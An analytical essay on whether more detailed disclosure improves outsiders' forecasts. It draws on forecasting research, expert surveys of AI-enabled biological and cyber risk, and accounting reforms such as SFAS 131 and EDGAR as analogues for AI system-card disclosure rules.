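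Markman treats this as no real change in accuracy, but a four-point gain would be useful. The same rough calculation gives a Brier score of 0.236 both before and after, because the extra overconfidence almost exactly cancelled the extra accuracy. Someone who knew these forecasters' record could have replaced their stated confidence with their usual success rate, which would have improved the score from 0.233 to 0.221, or about 5%. So the statistics contained useful information, but a reader who took the forecasters' confidence at face value would not have benefited from it.

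In some cases, the extra fact itself makes forecasts worse. *The illusion of knowledge* (2007) describes experiments in which basketball fans predicted games from statistics, with or without the teams' names. Knowing the names made them less accurate and more confident, and they earned less when they bet real money. Presumably, fans who see a famous name put too much weight on reputation. Outsiders reading about an AI model almost always know who made it, and they might make the same mistake.

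### Which details are worth having

These results don't mean that five facts are always enough. Slovic's handicappers chose their five favourite facts first, so they considered everything they received later less useful. AI forecasters often lack the facts they would choose first. For example, they would put a developer's training compute near the top of their list, but no American law requires developers to publish it.

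According to the CIA chapter, analysts' accuracy barely improves when they get more detail about factors they have already considered, or facts about factors that make no difference. Both still raise their confidence, because so much data seems to support the conclusion. Accuracy does improve when analysts get more accurate values for the most important factors, or learn that they were wrong about which factors those are.

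By that standard, a twentieth coding score for a model already known to be good at coding would mostly make outsiders more confident. Their forecasts could become more accurate if they had a first reliable figure for the share of computing used for training. Slovic's experiment is therefore a better warning about adding detail to an already long system card than about releasing an important number for the first time.

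The chapter also separates problems that analysts can solve with an agreed method, such as judging whether a military division is ready for combat, from problems where they must first decide what matters. Better data improve answers to the first kind fairly directly, but answers to the second depend at least as much on the analyst's theory as on the data. Projecting next year's computing from past figures is close to the first kind. Estimating the chance of an AI-enabled epidemic is clearly the second kind, so more data may help less with it.

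People are poor judges of which information helps them, so asking outsiders which disclosures they find useful won't show whether those disclosures improve their forecasts. The chapter describes experiments in which experts made many predictions, such as stock analysts assessing 50 securities, and then explained how they had weighed each factor. A statistical model fitted to the experts' predictions always described their method more accurately than their own explanations did. The experts thought they were combining many factors when they mostly relied on a few. If forecasters say that a new section of a system card helped them, a researcher should still compare their scores with those of forecasters who didn't see it.

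Some people might only need to pick out the useful facts more efficiently, but expertise alone doesn't seem to give people this skill. The chapter also describes a 1965 study by Stuart Oskamp, in which 32 psychologists read a man's case history in four parts and answered 25 questions about his personality after each part. By the end, they were much more confident but hardly more accurate.

### Practice, feedback and an hour of training

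The best evidence that forecasters' confidence need not grow faster than their accuracy comes from a tournament sponsored by the American intelligence agencies' research arm. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions about world events. On average, the forecasters were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely and were right 63.3% of the time. While a question was open, their accuracy and confidence rose at about the same rate, with only a small gap between them.

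These forecasters worked under much better conditions than Slovic's handicappers. They chose what to read, could update a forecast whenever they liked, and saw their Brier scores after questions closed. Many spent several hours a week on research.

However, Moore and colleagues didn't control how much information anyone received. A question about whether a government will fall by Friday gets easier by Thursday even for someone who has read very little, so the rise in accuracy can't tell us how much the reading contributed. What they did assign at random was an hour of online training in probability, and membership of a team that shared its reasoning online:

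| Group | Average confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% |
| Alone, with training | 63.5% | 61.5% |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% |
| Team, with training | 64.3% | 63.6% |

Training mainly reduced overconfidence, while teamwork mainly improved accuracy. Together they cut the gap between confidence and accuracy from about four percentage points to less than one. An hour of training costs little compared with writing and enforcing a disclosure rule, so a government that wants better AI forecasts should probably pay for both.

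It is less clear how far this applies to catastrophes. The tournament's organizers left out questions about events that seemed less than 10% or more than 90% likely, and most questions closed within a year. Forecasters therefore got regular feedback on uncertain events, but people forecasting a 0.3% annual risk won't get that feedback. Even in the tournament, when people said they were certain, they were right only 84% of the time.

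### How test results change forecasts of an epidemic

Studies of AI risk have mostly asked people how they would react to hypothetical information. The largest on biological weapons, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, then estimated it again assuming that AI models had reached various levels of ability.

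The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if a model could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of problems about experiments that have gone wrong. The superforecasters gave similar answers, according to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its own study.

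The experts said a single evaluation result would multiply their estimate by five. But such epidemics are too rare to test whether the new estimate would be more accurate.

Outsiders could check one of the study's forecasts, and it was badly wrong. Most participants thought no model would match the top virologists until after 2030. By April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched them. Prompt publication of test scores would have corrected this mistake, which is a fair argument for disclosure, though in this case outsiders found the answer by running the test themselves.

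The experts' answers also show how a researcher could rank possible disclosures before any law requires them. Suppose a test has a chance *w* of giving a worrying result. A forecaster would put the risk at $p_1$ after a worrying result and at $p_0$ after a reassuring one. If these beliefs are right, learning the result improves their expected Brier score by

$$w(1-w)(p_1-p_0)^2$$

By the law of total variance, learning a test result improves a forecaster's expected Brier score by the variance of the revised estimate. A dramatic result therefore isn't necessarily the most useful one to ask about. If the estimated risk is 1% and a result with a 1% chance of occurring would triple it, learning whether that result occurred improves the expected score by about 0.000004. A test that is equally likely to move the estimate to 1.5% or 0.5% improves it by 0.000025, about six times as much.

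The weakness of this method is that it relies on forecasters to know how they would react. Someone who gives the experts' two median answers, 0.3% overall and 1.5% if a model matches the virologists, must think the match has at most a 20% chance, because a higher chance would push the overall figure above 0.3%. Once a model did match the virologists, this person should have raised their overall forecast close to 1.5%, unless other news was reassuring.

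A later panel suggests that forecasters didn't raise their estimates as much as they had said they would. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists after August 2025, months after o3 had passed the test. Their median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3%, for a slightly broader event that also included outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. The comparison is rough because the panels had different members, and some in the later panel may not have heard about the test. But it gives a reason to doubt that people will react to a disclosure as strongly as they say.

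### What happened when forecasters saw a real result

Parry and colleagues also observed forecasters reacting to actual evidence. A nonprofit called Active Site had asked 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt tasks needed to reconstruct a virus. It randomly let some use AI models as well as the internet, and removed the biological safeguards from some of the models. The forecasters predicted how many people in each group would complete all three main tasks within eight weeks:

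| Group in the trial | Median forecast | Superforecasters | Virologists | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 8% | 30% | 6.6% |
| Internet and AI models | 27% | 16% | 40% | 5.2% |

The difference between the groups was small enough to be due to chance. Most forecasters had expected AI to help far more than it did. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, although the groups of forecasters were small.

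Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the results and gave new estimates of the risk of an outbreak. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median fell by only a third, from 0.3% to 0.2%, even though the forecasters had overestimated success in the AI group by a factor of five. They made much larger cuts to their estimates of the chance that novices could carry out the full process of making a virus. This difference makes sense because an outbreak also requires someone who wants to cause one, and forecasters can learn little about that from a laboratory trial.

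The forecasters also agreed more closely after the results came out. They saw each other's forecasts at the same time as the results, so it is unclear which of the two brought them closer together. For a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models, the middle half of the panel predicted a success rate between 6% and 7.5% in the AI group. That range is very narrow, given that chance alone would typically move the result by about three percentage points if each group had about 76 people.

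If Active Site repeats the trial, researchers could still score the predictions that people made before and after seeing the 2025 result, and find out whether seeing it improved their accuracy. Most AI studies lack this kind of check. An even better test would show the 2025 result to only a random half of the forecasters.

### What a benchmark score means for risk

A score on a standard test, or benchmark, doesn't directly measure how often criminals will succeed, so someone has to estimate one from the other. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked cybersecurity experts to do so. The study used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles that lists the fastest human team's time for each. The experts considered five puzzles, which had taken those teams between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours. For each, they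 assumed it was the hardest puzzle a model could solve and estimated the chance that a criminal group using the model would succeed in developing malware. The starting figure, for a group without AI, was 25%.

The experts thought that models available at the time would raise this from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to 40–65%. The wide range came largely from a disagreement between two discussion groups that had seen the same evidence. For a model able to solve the fourth puzzle, which had taken the fastest team about four hours, final estimates in one group were 55–60%, while both experts who answered in the other said 33%. The first group thought the model would give unskilled criminals abilities they lacked, while the second thought that solving neat puzzles has little to do with the messy work of building malware.

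Only seven experts answered throughout, and Murray and colleagues excluded two of them for misreading the question. They allowed fifteen minutes per puzzle, and they measured how estimates changed and how much participants disagreed, but not how accurate the estimates were. Even so, a sixth puzzle probably would not have brought the two groups into agreement, because they needed evidence about whether puzzle scores predict real attacks.

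The experts also asked much simpler questions about whether the model could solve a puzzle every time or only once, and whether it needed several attempts. A developer knows the answers and could publish them in a line or two, though the state laws don't require it.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* also tries to turn evaluation results into an estimate of catastrophic risk. It considers a case in which AI enables an extra 10% of people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The estimated yearly chance that a lone attacker would cause an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which amounts to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave similar median estimates. This is only mildly reassuring, because they could see the report's estimates when they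 made their own.

Such models break a catastrophe into steps, much as a segment report breaks down a company's earnings. This can make errors worse if the same mistake affects every step. Suppose an attack has five steps and a forecaster can estimate each step's probability to within a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent, the combined estimate is accurate to within a factor of about 2.5. If the forecaster overrates the AI model's general ability, every estimate will be too high and the combined error could reach a factor of 7.6.

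This is a realistic worry. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection, yet most current risk models treat the steps as independent. Jackson, Raman and colleagues also organized a workshop of 22 specialists, where participants doubted that the available data justified more complicated models and warned that finer detail might give "a false sense of accuracy". Their warning matches what Slovic found in a different setting, but it is an opinion, not a measurement.

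### AI forecasters

Experts are expensive and soon get tired, so researchers have started asking language models for risk estimates instead. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a language model takes the role of several imaginary cybersecurity experts in turn and gives an estimate with reasons for each, and the researchers average the estimates. To check the method, they had the model estimate from descriptions of Cybench puzzles how long the fastest human team had taken to solve them, and its answers reflected the puzzles' difficulty. They also checked whether its risk estimates rose with puzzle difficulty, whether they responded sensibly to stronger attackers or defenders, and how they compared with human experts' estimates.

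The researchers had known answers to score against only for the puzzle times, so a method could pass the other checks and still overestimate every risk tenfold. In the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe, some participants objected that the evidence for simulated experts was thin, while others were encouraged by studies in which the simulated experts' estimates closely followed those of humans. But matching human experts is weak evidence of accuracy, because most of them were off by at least five years on the virology test.

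AI forecasters may be more useful than human ones for testing disclosure rules, because a person who has read a detailed report can't then forecast as if they had seen only the summary. A researcher can give one copy of a language model the summary and another copy the full report, ask both the same hundred questions, and repeat this with different reports at little cost. The questions would have to concern events after the model's training data ends, since otherwise that data might contain the answers. The experiment would show whether more detail made the model's forecasts more accurate or only more confident, though the results might not apply to human readers, who have limited time and patience.

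## Whether analysts forecast better after the 1997 US segment rule

By the early 1970s, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, already required companies to report results by product line. *The Impact of SFAS No. 131 on Information and Monitoring* (Berger and Hann, 2003) quotes Collins's 1975 argument for such figures, which is that investors can combine a company's results in each business with outside data on each industry. For example, an investor who knows how much of a company's revenue comes from aircraft and how much from kitchen appliances can apply a different growth rate to each.

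A 1993 review by Pacter, as summarized by Berger and Hann, concluded that segment figures improved both statistical forecasts and analysts' earnings estimates. Segment revenue was generally enough to produce the improvement, though some studies found that segment earnings also helped.

### How a large company could report one segment

In 1976 the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that writes American accounting standards, issued SFAS 14. It required companies to report revenue, operating profit and assets for each "industry segment", which could be a single product or a group of related ones. Managers could interpret "related" very broadly. According to the magazine CFO, the FASB looked at almost 7,000 public companies and found that about 75% had claimed to operate in only one industry segment between 1985 and 1991. Many of them did have only one business, but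 IBM also reported a single segment.

SFAS 131, issued in June 1997, required companies to report results by the divisions management used internally instead of by industry. A company had to report each part of the business whose results its top decision maker regularly reviewed, if that part made up at least 10% of revenue, profit or assets. IBM, for example, went from reporting one segment to seven. Deloitte's *Management Approach to Segment Reporting* explains that the FASB expected that seeing a company "through the eyes of management" would help outsiders predict what managers would do next.

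The new figures were less standardized, however. Under SFAS 14, segment results followed the same accounting rules as the company's main accounts. SFAS 131 does not define segment profit or segment assets, according to the SEC's *Segment Reporting*, a 1999 release on the change. Companies report whatever measure their managers use, then reconcile the total with the main accounts. Pat McConnell, an analyst at the bank Bear Stearns, told CFO that she was "very surprised" by this. Analysts got the extra detail they had lobbied for, but two companies' segment profits might no longer be measured the same way.

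### The same year under both rules

A simple comparison of company reports before and after 1997 would mix the effect of the rule with real changes in the companies, such as mergers. Berger and Hann avoided this problem by using restated figures, which they collected by hand. SFAS 131 made companies restate earlier years, and most companies adopted it for 1998, so they published their 1997 results first under the old rule and then again under the new one.

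The researchers dropped the 20% of companies whose totals had changed for some other reason. Boeing, for example, had reported revenue of $22.7 billion for 1996 but restated it as $35.5 billion after merging with McDonnell Douglas. The researchers also combined regional divisions that sold the same thing, so they treated PepsiCo's four reported segments as two, Frito-Lay and Pepsi-Cola.

This left 2,999 companies. The share reporting more than one segment rose from 22% to 40%, and the average number of segments rose from 1.41 to 1.79. Of the 2,335 companies that had reported one segment, 543 reported more than one under the new rule. About three-quarters of the sample reported the same number as before.

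The number of segments is an imperfect measure of detail. Ettredge, Kwon and colleagues (2006), in *The Effect of SFAS No. 131 on the Cross-Segment Variability of Profits*, studied companies that reported several segments both before and after the rule. Most of these companies kept the same number of segments or reported fewer, yet the gap between their most and least profitable segments widened. The gap also corresponded more closely to differences in profitability between single-business companies in the same industries. These companies had apparently divided their businesses into more informative segments without adding any. For the same reason, the number of evaluations in a system card would be a misleading measure of its detail.

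### Putting both sets of figures into a formula

Restatement let Berger and Hann put the old and new breakdowns of the same year into one formula and check which gave the better forecast of the following year, a test that human forecasters can't take.

If segment *i* had revenue $s_i$ and profit $e_i$, and its industry's expected growth rate was $g_i$, the forecasts were

$$\text{Revenue} = \sum_i s_i(1+g_i) \qquad \text{Profit} = \sum_i \frac{e_i}{s_i}\,s_i(1+g_i)$$

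with an adjustment for segments that made losses. So the formula assumes that each segment grows with its industry and keeps last year's profit margin.

Suppose a company has revenue of 100 and profit of 10, and its main industry will grow by 10%. If it reports only one segment, the formula predicts revenue of 110 and profit of 11. Then the company reveals that half its revenue and 80% of its profit come from an industry that will grow by only 2%. The revenue forecast falls to 106 and the profit forecast to about 10.4.

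At companies that reported more segments under the new rule, the average errors, as a percentage of the share price, were:

| Forecast | Old breakdown | New breakdown | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 35.6% | 33.7% | 641 |
| Earnings | 7.5% | 8.9% | 514 |

The finer breakdown reduced the error in revenue forecasts by about 5%, although the evidence for this is statistically weak. It increased the error in earnings forecasts by 18%, and the evidence for that is much stronger.

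Berger and Hann suggest that the earnings forecasts got worse because SFAS 131 left segment profit undefined. Their averages support this. The new breakdown raised the average revenue forecast by less than 1% but cut the average earnings forecast by 23%, from $3.59 to $2.77 a share. Differences in industry growth barely affected revenue, so the new profit figures are more likely to have caused the drop. For some companies, the formula used the growth that industries later achieved, so the test only approximates what a forecaster could have done at the time.

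AI evaluations resemble segment profit more than revenue, because each developer chooses its own tests and conditions. Someone who mechanically extrapolates from these scores could forecast less accurately than someone who ignores them.

### What happened to analysts' forecasts

Analysts don't have to use a formula. They can ask what a company has left out of its segment profit, or ignore a figure that looks odd. To see whether they benefited, Berger and Hann took their average forecast of next year's earnings in the 180 days after a company's last annual report under the old rule, and again after its first under the new one. The average errors, as a percentage of the share price, were:

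| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 387 companies whose segments changed | 2.41% | 1.94% | −0.47 |
| 1,101 companies whose segments didn't | 2.98% | 3.26% | +0.28 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −0.75 |

This design is called difference-in-differences. Earnings may be easier to predict in one year than in the next for reasons unrelated to accounting, so the companies with unchanged segments provide an estimate of how errors would have changed anyway. Their errors rose by 0.28 points. The same rise at the other companies would have taken errors from 2.41% to 2.69%, but errors there fell to 1.94%, which is 0.75 points lower. For a $50 share, analysts' forecasts missed by about $0.97 when they would otherwise have missed by about $1.35.

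The published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.15 to 1.35 points, so the improvement is probably real but could be small. When Berger and Hann adjusted for company size, losses, the number of analysts and other differences, they estimated a gain of 0.91 points. Each additional segment was associated with a gain of 0.46 points.

The estimate assumes that forecast errors in the two groups would have moved in parallel without the rule. The data cover only one year before the rule and one year after, so they can't show whether the errors were moving in parallel beforehand. There is also reason to doubt the assumption, because single-business companies may have become harder to predict during the technology boom of 1999. In the full sample, about four-fifths of the companies whose number of segments stayed the same had only one. More than a third of the estimated effect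 comes from a rise in errors at companies with unchanged segment numbers, and that rise is small enough to be due to chance.

SFAS 131 also required segment figures in quarterly reports for the first time. According to the SEC release, companies with calendar-year accounts would start with the first quarter of 1999, so analysts could have seen one or two quarterly breakdowns during the 180 days in which Berger and Hann collected the later forecasts. Companies with one segment had no comparable breakdown to add. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from more frequent reporting, which an AI disclosure rule could require without requiring more detail.

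Companies may also have become more predictable. Berger and Hann found that the more a company's new figures showed profitable divisions funding investment in weaker ones, the more it then cut that funding. The average cut was about half the newly revealed amount, though they caution that some managers may have changed the accounting instead of the spending. If disclosure makes a company simplify its business, analysts' errors can fall without the analysts learning anything. A legislator might welcome the same effect in AI, but it would be hard to distinguish from better forecasting.

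The result for revenue forecasts was inconclusive, consistent with a substantial benefit or none. Errors rose from 11.34% to 11.82% of the share price at 174 companies whose segments changed, and from 10.79% to 12.94% at 484 whose segments didn't. The rise was 1.67 percentage points smaller where segments changed, but the 95% interval runs from 5.6 points smaller to 2.3 points larger.

### How much analysts already knew

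With the new data, the formula predicted revenue better but earnings worse. Analysts got better at forecasting earnings, but their revenue forecasts did not reliably improve. A likely explanation is that analysts had already worked out most of the revenue split.

Berger and Hann looked for signs that analysts already knew some of the information in the new breakdowns before companies published them. They compared analysts' forecasts from that period with a formula's predictions, calculated once from the old breakdowns and once from the new ones. If analysts knew only the old figures, their forecasts should have followed the predictions based on those figures more closely. For earnings, at 432 companies, the two sets of predictions explained analysts' forecasts equally well. For revenue, at 235 companies, predictions from the new, still unpublished breakdowns explained 78% of the variation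 in forecasts, compared with 76% for the old ones, a small but statistically significant difference.

The earnings result is weaker evidence than it seems, because two forecasts for the same company will resemble each other, and analysts' forecasts would correlate with both even if the analysts had no new information. The revenue result is stronger evidence that they had some. They probably got it from their own research, since Berger and Hann checked the quarterly filings of 100 companies and found that none had adopted the new rule early.

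A study of disclosure can therefore measure only how much it adds to what outsiders had already found out. Stock analysts already knew a lot because they follow large companies full time. Most people who forecast AI risks have less time and worse access, so they might gain more from a disclosure than stock analysts did. But they might also be worse at interpreting it.

### Companies that had hidden profitable businesses

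Botosan and Stanford (2005), in *Managers' motives to withhold segment disclosures*, studied only companies that had reported a single segment and began reporting several under SFAS 131. Analysts potentially had the most to gain from these companies' new disclosures. After the change, analysts relied more on public data, but Botosan and Stanford found weak evidence that overall uncertainty and the squared error of the average forecast rose slightly.

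Relying more on public data could make analysts' average forecast less accurate even if each analyst stayed as accurate as before, because averaging doesn't cancel errors that analysts share.

It isn't obvious why Botosan and Stanford's result differs from Berger and Hann's. The choice of companies probably explains only part of the difference, because nearly three-quarters of the companies in Berger and Hann's full sample whose number of segments changed had also reported only one segment before the rule.

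The difference in how the studies measure error may matter more. Berger and Hann averaged absolute errors, while a squared error gives large misses extra weight. If analysts miss by 2% of the share price at each of two companies, and after a rule change they miss by 1% at one and 2.8% at the other, the average absolute error falls from 2 to 1.9, but the average squared error rises from 4 to 4.42. Both studies could be right if the new data improved forecasts for most companies but badly misled analysts about a few. That pattern would be worrying for AI risk, where large misses matter most.

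On balance, the evidence suggests that forecasts improved modestly. Botosan and Stanford describe their own evidence of larger errors as weak. Venkataraman's 2001 doctoral thesis, as summarized by Berger and Hann, also found that accuracy improved more at companies that changed their segments. The precision of the information analysts had in common increased more at those companies too, which fits Botosan and Stanford's finding that analysts relied more on public data.

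Botosan and Stanford also found that these companies had used the freedom in SFAS 14 to hide profitable segments in industries with less competition than their main one. They found no sign that the companies were covering up poor performance. Reporting everything together made the companies look, wrongly, as if they were doing worse than their competitors.

This is the opposite of what Verrecchia's simple model predicts, which is that silent companies have bad news. An investor who took a single segment as a sign of trouble would often have been wrong. Berger and Hann suspected that some companies had been hiding failed attempts to diversify, partly because the new data lowered the formula's earnings forecast for 401 companies and raised it for only 154. But if undefined profit measures distorted those forecasts, the count is poor evidence of bad news. They examined another possible explanation,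 commercial secrecy, in work published in 2007.

### What share prices anticipated

Share prices offer a check on analysts, since investors lose money when they misjudge a company. Berger and Hann imagined an investor who had the new breakdowns a year before everyone else. The investor bought shares in companies whose forecast revenue and earnings were both higher when the formula used the new data, and bet against companies where both were lower. Over twelve months, this strategy would have beaten the returns on similar companies by 14%. No real investor could have followed it, but the hypothetical profit shows that prices didn't yet reflect everything in the new figures.

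Almost all of the profit came from betting against companies. Investors had apparently missed more of the bad news than the good, which is hard to reconcile with Botosan and Stanford's account. But the samples of companies were different, and a business can be profitable and still be worth less than investors thought.

Ettredge, Kwon and colleagues (2005), in *The Impact of SFAS No. 131 Business Segment Data*, used a more direct measure of anticipation. If investors can foresee next year's earnings, this year's share returns should already reflect them. In its simplest form, the test fits the equation

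$$R_t = a + bX_t + cX_{t+1}$$

where $R_t$ is this year's return and $X_t$ and $X_{t+1}$ are this year's and next year's earnings. A larger *c* means that prices anticipate more. It rose at companies that began reporting several segments and at those that had reported several all along. It didn't change at companies that had one segment throughout, which makes some unrelated event in the same years a less likely explanation.

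This supports Berger and Hann's finding with different data, although *c* measures how closely prices track future earnings and can't be converted into a forecast error. Including companies that had always reported several segments is especially useful, because a study that only counted segments might have classed many of them as unaffected.

The dissertation *Essays on Mandatory and Voluntary Disclosure* separates future earnings into a part that moves with the industry and a part specific to the company. At companies that had previously combined segments, stock prices reflected the industry part of future earnings much better after the rule, but how well they reflected the company-specific part didn't change significantly. This is what one would expect from Collins's argument. Investors could use the breakdown to decide which industry forecasts to use and in what proportions, but they could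 learn little from it about how well a particular company would do within its industry.

For AI, this suggests that a disclosed figure is most useful when outsiders have other information to combine it with. They can use a developer's training compute to estimate capability because researchers have studied how capability grows with compute across many models. A score on a private test that no other developer uses may be just as detailed, but outsiders have nothing like an industry forecast to combine with it.

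### More detail on sales, less on profits abroad

SFAS 131 also removed some detail. Companies had complained about the cost of revealing more business segments, and the FASB compromised by no longer requiring them to report profits by region unless they were organized that way. They still had to report foreign sales, and now had to name each individually important country, whereas before they could report by broad region.

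Behn, Nichols and Street (2002), in *The Predictive Ability of Geographic Segment Disclosures by U.S. Companies*, found that forecasting models were significantly more accurate with the new geographic sales data than with the old. Their further analysis suggested that the country-level figures might be the reason. A forecaster can apply the expected growth of Brazil's economy to a company's sales in Brazil, but can't do this with a "Western Hemisphere" total that doesn't show which countries the sales came from.

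Losing the regional profit figures seems to have done little harm to analysts' forecasts. In *The Impact of Nondisclosure of Geographic Segment Earnings on Earnings Predictability*, Hope, Thomas and Winterbotham followed 688 American multinationals, of which 509 stopped publishing earnings by region. The average forecast error rose from 1.51% to 2.37% of the share price at the companies that stopped, and from 1.62% to 2.31% at the 179 that continued. After adjusting for other differences between companies, they estimated that the error rose 0.13 percentage points more at companies that stopped, which could easily be due to chance. They also found no effect on how much analysts disagreed.

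Hope and colleagues conclude that the FASB's decision didn't hamper forecasts, which is a little stronger than their evidence supports. The test statistic implies a 95% interval from about −0.6 to 0.9 points. That rules out a very large loss, but the upper end is a loss as large as the improvement that Berger and Hann credited to SFAS 131. Analysts may also have replaced the missing figures with their own research, which the study didn't control for.

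Hope and colleagues' findings are also a reason for caution about Berger and Hann's result. Both groups of multinationals reported more business segments after the rule, yet forecasts for both got worse. The two studies mostly used 1999 as the year after the change, but Hope and colleagues compared it with 1997, while Berger and Hann compared it with 1998, when Russia's default shook financial markets. If 1998 was unusually hard to forecast at companies with several businesses, some of the later improvement was a return to normal. A comparison group should correct for a shock's effect on all companies, but not for any extra effect on diversified ones. Researchers could be more confident with several years of data before and after a rule, or with evidence from the same kind of rule in other countries, which IFRS 8 later provided.

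Apart from any use in forecasting, geographic profit figures may have helped shareholders monitor managers. *Managerial Empire Building and Firm Disclosure* links the loss of these figures to faster expansion abroad, lower foreign profit margins and lower company values, and attributes this to weaker shareholder scrutiny of managers. These differences appeared only after SFAS 131 took effect, and only in foreign operations.

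## What later reforms show about how much detail helps, and whom

Companies whose segments changed under SFAS 131 differed from the others in many ways, so it is hard to be sure that the rule is what improved analysts' forecasts. A few years earlier, the SEC had unintentionally come much closer to a proper experiment when it put company filings online in stages and, among companies of similar size, chose at random which would go first.

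### Putting existing filings online

Companies used to mail paper filings to the SEC. Anyone who wanted to read them had to visit a reference room in Chicago, New York or Washington, or pay a data vendor. Ford's 1994 annual report would have cost $145 from one vendor, plus an hourly fee, as Chang, Ljungqvist and Tseng report in *Do Corporate Disclosures Constrain Strategic Analyst Behavior?* (2020). Free access through EDGAR, the SEC's electronic filing system, began in January 1994, and by May 1996 every company registered with the SEC had to file through it.

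Chang and colleagues matched 2,158 companies whose filings had just gone online with 2,158 similar companies that were still waiting. The companies had to disclose the same things as before, but far more people could now read them. These were the changes relative to the companies still waiting, with the first four rows referring to forecasts of the next quarter's earnings:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
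| Average forecast error | −24% |
| Average optimism (forecast minus outcome) | −51% |
| Disagreement among analysts | −12% |
| Boldness (an analyst's distance from the others) | −20% |
| Number of analysts covering the company | −7% |
| Effect of analysts' forecasts on the share price | −11% |

Many of the brokers that employ analysts had probably been paying for the filings already, so it isn't obvious why the forecasts improved. Chang and colleagues favor the explanation that flattering a company became riskier once any investor could compare an analyst's forecast with the company's own filings. Analysts may flatter a company because their employer wants to sell it banking services, or because its managers may be less helpful to a critic. Consistent with this explanation, behavior changed most among analysts with ties to management and those who served small investors. Optimism also fell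 slightly more than error in absolute terms, so less flattery could account for the whole gain in accuracy.

Analysts may have shifted some of their flattery from earnings forecasts to recommendations to buy or sell. These recommendations became more favorable, by the equivalent of a one-notch upgrade at one company in ten, and they are much harder to prove wrong than forecasts. Some people who forecast AI risk also depend on developers, for funding or access to models. If developers published figures, readers could check these forecasts too, but only those specific enough to be proved wrong. A verdict that a model is "acceptably safe" would still leave plenty of room for bias.

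The experiment also provides evidence on whether public disclosure crowds out private research. The average company lost 7% of its analysts, and the remaining analysts' forecasts differed less from one another. The average forecast still improved, so the disclosure added more than enough to make up for any independent research that was lost. Gao and Huang, who also studied EDGAR, found that analyst coverage rose. Chang and colleagues could reproduce that result when they stopped matching companies on size and used the SEC's provisional dates, so the findings seem to differ because the studies used different methods.

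The study's sample leans toward small companies, worth $199 million on average, compared with $861 million for the average listed company. Frontier developers already attract intense scrutiny, so easier access to their documents would probably matter less.

EDGAR is better evidence that wider access helps than that finer detail does. System cards and safety frameworks are already free to read, so the nearest AI equivalent to EDGAR would be to publish material that developers now send only to regulators, such as the summaries of risk from internal use that California requires.

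### Reforms that gave outsiders new information

In 2012 China required listed companies to disclose more about their research and development. They had to describe its goals, progress and expected results, and predict how it would affect the company's future. They also had to report research spending as a share of sales or net assets, and explain any change of more than 30%. Analysts' forecasts for the affected companies then became less accurate, and analysts disagreed more. The effect was larger at state-owned companies and in industries with little competition. Both the amount of detail and analysts' ability to interpret it seem to have contributed.

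American laws on data breaches are a closer match for AI incident reporting. California passed the first in 2002, and by 2018 every state required companies to tell people when their personal information was accessed without authorization. *The Effect of Data Breach Disclosure Laws on Analysts' Forecasts* (Song, 2026), a master's thesis, uses the different adoption dates to compare companies headquartered in states with and without a law, over 27,118 company-years. With a law, disagreement among analysts was about 13% lower and forecast error was about 12% lower, though the result for error is significant only at the 10% level.

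There are reasons to doubt that the laws did this. They protect a state's residents wherever the company is based, so a Texan retailer with Californian customers had to comply with California's law years before Texas passed its own. Classifying companies by headquarters should normally make an effect harder to detect, so finding such a large one is more puzzling. The improvement also appears in the year a state signed its law, although California's, for example, didn't take effect until the following July. Most companies don't suffer a serious breach in a typical year, so news of breaches seems unlikely to cut the average error in earnings forecasts by an eighth. Song suggests that companies may have tightened their internal controls and become more predictable, but doesn't test this. If so, the laws improved forecasts by changing companies rather than by informing analysts.

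A European reform let analysts learn about listed companies from the accounts of private ones. A 2003 EU directive required member states to put the accounts of limited-liability companies on electronic registers, which they did in different years. Before then, researching a private British company meant visiting or writing to the register's offices, and German companies published their accounts in printed newspapers. *Private Firm Information Dissemination and Analysts' Public Firm Forecast Accuracy* estimates that errors in analysts' forecasts for listed companies fell by about 20% once a country's register went online. The gain was larger for listed companies with private suppliers, customers or competitors, and where private companies filed early enough in the year for their accounts to be useful.

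The registers also did some harm. Private-equity investors put more money into private companies and less into listed ones, trading in listed companies fell, and fewer analysts covered them. The gain in accuracy was much smaller for the listed companies that analysts had lost the most reason to follow. Something similar could happen in AI if one developer's detailed disclosures drew forecasters away from its rivals.

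This finding is useful for AI because it shows that other companies' disclosures can also help people forecast a company. Chip makers, cloud providers and smaller developers have information relevant to what the largest developers will do next. The American state laws require little disclosure from smaller developers and none from suppliers. The number of chips a supplier delivered might improve a forecast of a developer's training compute more than another page in that developer's own report would.

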